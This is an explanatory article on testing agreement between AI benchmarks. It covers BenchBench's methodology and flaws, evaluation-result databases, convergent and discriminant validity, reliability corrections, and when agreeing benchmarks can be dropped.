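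The leaderboard colours Z-scores on a scale from red to green, with 0 in the middle, and doesn't apply the cut-off of −1. A benchmark with a Z-score of −0.8 can therefore appear reddish, although it agrees with the reference by the paper's rule.

### Benchmarks compared with themselves

The leaderboard also includes the eight benchmarks that make up the aggregate, and the code compares each of them with an aggregate that contains its own results. This gives them an advantage over benchmarks outside the aggregate.

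An extreme case shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose the eight benchmarks rank the same models in completely unrelated ways. A ninth benchmark, unrelated to all of them, would have an average correlation of 0 with the aggregate. But each of the eight would have a Pearson correlation of about 1/√8 = 0.35 with it, because its own win rates make up one eighth of the aggregate. The corresponding tau is about 0.23. Real benchmarks are much more correlated with each other, which makes the advantage smaller but doesn't remove it. The inflated scores also raise the mean of the pool, which lowers the Z-scores of the benchmarks outside it.

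Missing results make the problem worse. To enter the aggregate, a model needs results on only a third of the chosen benchmarks, rounded down, which is two of the eight. Those two could even be the two editions of HELM. If a model has only two results, each benchmark accounts for half of its mean win rate. If all the models in a test had results on only the same two unrelated benchmarks, each benchmark would have an average tau of 0.5 with the aggregate.

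The usual remedy is to leave the target benchmark out of the aggregate. Users can do this themselves by removing it from the list and running the test again. The code could also require more results for each model, but fewer models would then qualify.

### Adding a benchmark

To test a new benchmark, a user uploads a table with one column for the models and another for their scores. The page suggests ten models, drawn at random from those in the aggregate with results on at least three of the benchmarks. If the upload shares fewer models with the aggregate than the chosen number, the page shows a warning and lists other models to try.

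The program still runs the test when the overlap is small, but it lowers the number of models to match and uses that number for every benchmark on the leaderboard. If an upload shares only four models, the program compares the new benchmark and all its competitors on four models, and chance strongly affects all the Z-scores.

The user then gets a report card with the benchmark's Z-score, its correlation with the aggregate and the p-value. One chart plots the models' scores on the benchmark against their mean win rates, so an unusual model is easy to spot. Another shows how the benchmark's correlation compares with those of other benchmarks.

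### Upkeep since 2024

BenchBench has seen little visible development since its first months. IBM's file list from about August 2025 shows that the leaderboard's main program had last changed about nine months earlier, when Perlitz enlarged the table, so the defaults described above were still in place. Perlitz's original copy on Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, was last updated on 8 November 2024 and was still running in June 2026. In July 2026, the GitHub page for IBM's *BenchBench Package* showed 19 stars and no published releases.

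The AI Alliance, a consortium that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, applies BenchBench to safety benchmarks in its *SafetyBAT Leaderboard*. The leaderboard also uses Z-scores and the same kind of aggregate.

Old results are a more serious problem than old software. People who build a benchmark in late 2026 want to test current models, but if the aggregate contains only models from 2024, they have to run those as well, and some may no longer be available. Even if they can run them, the test measures agreement on models that few people still use.

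BenchBench depends on volunteers to keep its benchmark results up to date. Contributors add a benchmark by submitting a file whose name gives the source and the date of the results. Someone has to collect the scores, match the different names that benchmarks use for the same model, and repeat the work when new models come out.

### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever, a newer project, could supply the results. It is a shared format and public database for AI evaluation results. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the multi-institution coalition launched it in February 2026. Leshem Choshen, a coauthor of the BenchBench paper, is one of its senior leaders, and two other coauthors, Asaf Yehudai and Elron Bandel, also take part.

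*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 4 May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record shows who ran the evaluation, which model they tested and how to read the score. It can also include the settings and the model's answer to each question. Programs convert results from three widely used evaluation tools, including HELM, into the shared format. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that repeating the evaluations would cost up to $370,000, even without agents and reasoning models. A benchmark builder could use the existing results as reference scores for free.

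One model can have several scores on the same benchmark, depending on how it was evaluated. Researchers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU because they used different evaluation software. A 15-point gap can move a model many places in a ranking, so an agreement test that mixes such scores partly measures differences in software. Every Eval Ever keeps both results and records where they came from, so researchers can choose comparable ones.

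Even with the same setup, two runs of a benchmark can use different examples. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 of HELM's benchmarks and compared the scores question by question with the official ones. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched. On a test that asks whether two product listings describe the same item, they couldn't compare the scores because the two runs used different examples.

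Most records lack the details needed to sort out such cases. The service or software that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of results. Averaging across the 31 source formats with equal weight, Batzner and colleagues found that only 23% of results included the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

The database is also sparse. Its 200,000 results would fill at most 0.4% of the roughly 50 million possible combinations of models and benchmarks, or about nine results per model. An agreement test needs models with results on both benchmarks, and it is hard to tell from the total how many such models any two benchmarks have. Popular models and benchmarks have far more results than the rest, so a test against a well-known reference has the best chance of finding enough models. Chatbot Arena, one of the most common references, is harder to include because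 the format only partly supports results based on people's preferences.

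## What agreement between benchmarks shows

Suppose that a new reasoning benchmark agrees closely with several established ones, and its builders conclude that it measures reasoning too. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The established benchmarks really measure reasoning.
2. A benchmark of a different ability would agree with them less.
3. The agreement doesn't come from something else the benchmarks share, such as a way of scoring answers.
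4. The agreement isn't peculiar to the models in the test.

The conclusion requires evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. The benchmark should correlate strongly with validated measures of the same or a similar concept, and less strongly with measures of different concepts. Comparing a reasoning benchmark only with other reasoning benchmarks provides no evidence of discriminant validity.

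In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed collecting both kinds of evidence at once by measuring several traits with several methods. If questionnaires about two different traits correlate more strongly than a questionnaire and an interview about the same trait, the method probably explains more of the agreement than the trait does.

### A study of 56 benchmarks

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped what the benchmarks' builders meant to measure under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four whose rankings seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers.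 They calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

They also compared results question by question, using benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which questions a model would get right, first from a single ability score for both benchmarks and then from a separate score for each. The predictions are rated on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the table shows how much using separate scores raised the rating. A gain near 0 means one ability explains the results on both benchmarks about as well as two.

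| Benchmarks in the pair | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

### Whether the reference is valid

According to Desai and colleagues, few if any existing benchmarks have this kind of evidence. A new benchmark can therefore agree with a reference benchmark that is itself invalid.

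The problem is worst for safety benchmarks. Capability benchmarks that test the same concept correlated consistently, but correlations among benchmarks of bias, refusal and safety detection (recognising unsafe content) varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. A new bias benchmark could therefore show high or low agreement depending on which existing one it is compared with. Comparing it with an aggregate of the existing benchmarks would give a steadier result, but it would be unclear what the aggregate measured.

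Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias may have several parts that needn't correlate. They compare such a concept to the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that needn't correlate either.

### Why unrelated benchmarks can agree

Models that are strong at one task tend to be strong at others, so benchmarks of different abilities can rank models similarly. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how far this applies to safety benchmarks. It gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score based on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and BBH. The score is the first principal component, the weighted combination of results that captures the most variation between models, and it captured 71% of that variation.

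Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with this score. The Spearman correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, both of which Ren and colleagues treat as benchmarks of alignment with human preferences. A developer could therefore raise its results on such benchmarks by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, the practice the paper's title refers to.

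General ability alone could account for nearly all of the agreement among the 12 capability benchmarks. If one component captures 71% of the variation, a typical benchmark correlates with it at about √0.71 = 0.84. Two benchmarks with nothing else in common would then correlate at about 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71. The average correlation between the 12 benchmarks was 0.675.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, June 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The main factor in these scores was general capability, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it. A second factor separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search. Together, the two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in subsets of the data with no missing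 scores. Those subsets were small, though, and the one with the most benchmarks (13) had only six models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted missing benchmark scores from the available scores. Hiding all other benchmarks in the target benchmark's category, such as mathematics, did not detectably change the predictions' accuracy, but hiding the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with the target reduced it. The benchmarks that rank models most similarly therefore need not cover the same subject.

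This undermines the second premise. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly across concepts as within them, except for summarisation. In the table, separate abilities improve the predictions slightly less for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark (0.011) than for two reasoning benchmarks (0.016). High agreement with reasoning benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a new benchmark measures reasoning rather than knowledge or general ability.

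Refusal and over-refusal are a clearer case. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, which refusal benchmarks can't detect. Models that did well on one kind of benchmark tended to do badly on the other, and treating the two as separate abilities helped more here than for any other pair of concepts.

A better test would remove the effect of general ability and check whether the benchmarks still agree. Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting the first principal component from each benchmark's results, but they leave this to future work. Until someone tries this, it is unclear how much of the agreement between capability benchmarks comes from the abilities they are named after.

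### Answer formats and scoring rules

Benchmarks can also agree because they use the same method. Desai and colleagues compared tests of racial and gender bias and found that the gender and race scores from one benchmark correlated more strongly than the gender scores from two different benchmarks. The opposite should be true if gender bias were a single thing that different benchmarks measured.

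They then looked at reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, which use three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a fixed answer, and free answers graded by a language model. Sharing a format predicted a higher correlation about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they divided the formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted higher agreement.

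Format and concept partly overlap in these benchmarks, so their effects are hard to separate. SGBench helps separate them because its multiple-choice version tests refusal. That version's model rankings were more similar to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of refusal benchmarks with free-form answers.

The rule for combining results into a total score also matters. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) examined two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, that test how well AI agents speed up real software. GSO's score is the share of tasks on which an agent's change works and speeds up the program at least as much as a reference solution.

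SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up on each task by that of the reference solution, sets a minimum of 0.001 for this ratio, and takes the harmonic mean across tasks. The harmonic mean of N ratios is N divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a task with a ratio of 1 adds 1 to the sum, while a task at the minimum adds 1,000. The ten tasks with the lowest ratios, out of 498, accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum, depending on the agent.

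Eight agents had results on both benchmarks. Chen and colleagues kept the agents' results on each task and changed only the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | Spearman correlation | Discordant pairs (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own rule | 0.45 | 9 |
| GSO's rule for both | 0.76 | 6 |
| SWE-fficiency's rule for both | 0.24 | 11 |

The benchmarks agree much better when scored with GSO's rule, so part of the original disagreement came from scoring rather than from what the tasks require. But a common rule doesn't always help, since SWE-fficiency's rule lowered the correlation. There are only eight agents, and each change comes from two or three pairs of them, so other agents might give different results. Rescoring is still an easy check to run before attributing low agreement to a difference in abilities.

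### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

Comparing a benchmark with several groups of other benchmarks can show that it is mislabeled. For example, one question in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, gives only the information that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason poorly.

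Desai and colleagues calculated BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks and with other bias benchmarks, ignoring the sign of each correlation. The average was 0.15 higher for the reasoning benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

The same test gave a difference of 0.14 for another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, which correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks. It has a model predict people's incomes from details such as race, sex and education, then compares the predictions for different groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may show larger gaps, which would explain the benchmark's negative correlation with knowledge. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, passed the test easily. Its average correlation with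 other over-refusal benchmarks was at least 0.52 higher than with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks.

The result for BBQ may not be specific to reasoning. Bias benchmarks agree poorly with each other, and reasoning is hard to distinguish from knowledge, so any benchmark that depends on general ability might give a similar result. Either way, high accuracy on BBQ is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

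### What low agreement can mean

A benchmark may disagree with a reference for at least three reasons. It may measure a different concept, possibly by design. It may be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure the concept it is meant to measure. Or it may be unreliable, meaning that its ranking of models would change with other questions, random seeds or settings. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* takes benchmark scores as given and doesn't measure reliability, but notes that reliability limits how well two benchmarks can agree.

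The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of target × reliability of reference)

A benchmark's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models rather than from chance. If two benchmarks have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, their observed correlation can be at most √0.56 ≈ 0.75 on average, even if they measure exactly the same ability. With normally distributed scores, that corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.54, which is below both fixed cut-offs that researchers have used (0.7 and 0.8).

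The formula can also be reversed to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.60 suggests a true correlation of 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. This correction assumes that the chance errors on the two benchmarks are independent. If both use the same language model as a judge, and the judge favours certain models, the shared error raises the observed correlation and the correction enlarges that increase.

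One way to estimate reliability is to split a benchmark's questions into two random halves and correlate the models' scores on them. A half is less reliable than the whole, so a correlation of h between the halves implies a reliability of 2h/(1 + h) for the full benchmark. For example, halves that correlate at 0.67 imply a reliability of 0.80.

Reliability also depends on how widely the models' true scores vary. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of one point and the true scores have a standard deviation of five points, reliability is 25/(25 + 1) = 0.96. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only one point, reliability is 0.5. This is one reason benchmarks agree less on closely ranked models.

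A benchmark that agrees strongly with another on five neighbouring models must therefore be quite reliable, as Perlitz and his coauthors point out. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 and their errors are independent, Spearman's formula implies that each has a reliability of at least 0.81.

### How much a larger benchmark helps

Rankings become steadier as a benchmark adds tasks. *STRABLE* (2026) measures this effect in a different kind of benchmark, which uses 108 tables containing text to compare prediction methods. Rankings from two separate sets of 54 tables had an average tau of 0.86. By extrapolation, rankings from two separate sets of 108 tables would have a tau of about 0.9 with each other, and each would have a tau of about 0.93 with the ideal ranking from an unlimited number of tables. The tau between the two sets is lower because chance affects both of their rankings.

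Even benchmarks built in the same way from the same kind of material would have an agreement score below 1. The overall ranking was stable, but it hid large differences between kinds of table. *STRABLE* compared the ranking on the third of tables with the fewest words per cell to the ranking on the third with the most, and the tau between them was only 0.09.

For AI agents, more tasks may hardly help. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. In October 2026, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank models. Their formula for reliability is

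σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/t + σ²(model × scaffold)/s + σ²(rest)/(ts)]

where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. Each σ² is a variance. The first is the variation due to lasting differences between models. The next two are due to models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks or with particular scaffolds. More tasks reduce the terms divided by t, but not the model × scaffold term.

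The nine benchmarks ranked complete agents very reliably, with reliability values between 0.935 and 0.994. They ranked the underlying models less reliably, with values between 0.148 and 0.841. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

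If the least and most reliable of the nine benchmarks measured the same ability and had independent errors, their average correlation would be only about √(0.148 × 0.841) = 0.35 by Spearman's formula. A low agreement score between agent benchmarks may therefore mean only that they used different scaffolds.

Combining benchmarks helped more than adding tasks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This supports the use of aggregate references, but the method of combining results matters. A plain average of the scores had a mean tau of 0.46 with four other agent benchmarks, compared with 0.79 for an estimate that adjusted for tasks, scaffolds and missing results. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

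### When agreement justifies dropping a benchmark

For practical purposes, Perlitz and his coauthors see no problem with running only the cheaper of two benchmarks that agree.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how well a model's scores on some benchmarks predict its scores on others. When they hid half of each model's scores, their method predicted the missing ones with a median error of 4.6 points. When they used five selected benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, the median error over all of a model's known scores was 3.93 points. This second figure understates the error because it counts the five input scores as perfect predictions and because they selected the five benchmarks using the same data.

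Such errors matter little when models are far apart. If two models' true scores differed by at least five points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. Across all pairs without ties, the predictions were right 83.8% of the time, which is equivalent to a tau of about 0.68. That isn't accurate enough for choosing among the best models, which can be within a point of each other, as the top three were on BrowseComp.

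Benchmarks that agree on current models may also not agree on newer ones. Liu and colleagues' benchmark of random words agreed well with SQuAD on older question-answering systems but poorly on pre-trained ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for the newest third of their models less accurately from the oldest third than from the middle third. But Desai and colleagues' findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024. People who drop a benchmark should run it occasionally on new models to check that the agreement holds.

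Perlitz and his coauthors warn that high agreement does not make new benchmarks unnecessary, because benchmarks that agree may still measure different qualities. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise say that a benchmark may be needed even if its scores are predictable. Running it can show where a model fails or whether the model has already seen the test data, and developers use the results to decide what to improve.

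For example, refusal and over-refusal scores are strongly inversely related, so either can often be used to predict the other. But if developers looked only at refusal scores, a model that refused every request would look ideal.

Agreement can also help people decide whether to retire an old benchmark. People usually stop using a benchmark once all new models do well on it. Perlitz and his coauthors add that the abilities people expect from models also change, so falling agreement with current benchmarks could be a sign that an old one is out of date. But it could also mean that the old benchmark tests something useful that newer ones leave out, so someone has to look at its content before retiring it.

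### When other evidence matters more

Perlitz and his coauthors acknowledge that choosing the right reference benchmarks can be hard. They also leave open when to use agreement testing and how to interpret the results. They consider the testing sometimes unnecessary because other evidence, such as careful design by experts, may be stronger, especially for benchmarks that measure something new. Low agreement can show that such a benchmark is different, but not that it is valid for its own purpose.

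Expert design isn't sufficient either. Experts built BBQ by hand, but its accuracy score still seems to depend heavily on reasoning. The correlations revealed this problem, and reading the questions suggested an explanation. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so builders of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and compare the results with the models' existing results for several concepts, including concepts the new benchmark isn't supposed to measure.
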